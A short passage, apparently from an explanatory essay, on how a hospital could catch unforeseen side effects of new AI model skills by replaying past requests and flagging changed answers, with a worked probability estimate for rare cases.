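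The hardest problem is a harm that nobody thought to test for. Whoever writes the plan doesn't need to foresee the date-filter skill, because a good allergy test would catch its side effect however the skill is worded. But if nobody thinks of allergies, the skill passes every test and goes live as a foreseen change. A plan can therefore cover unforeseen skills as long as someone foresaw the kinds of dangerous effects they have.

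The hospital can narrow this gap without knowing the correct answers. It could replay 2,000 recent requests with and without the new skill and list every answer that changed. If a skill described as affecting laboratory searches also changes an answer about allergies, that change falls outside the plan, and a person has to investigate. Ordinary variation in the model's answers would cause some false alarms, which repeated runs could help identify.

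Rare requests could still escape. If one request in 2,000 asks about an old allergy and also mentions a recent event, the chance that the replay contains none of them is

(1 − 1/2000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Replaying 6,000 requests would lower this to about 5 percent.
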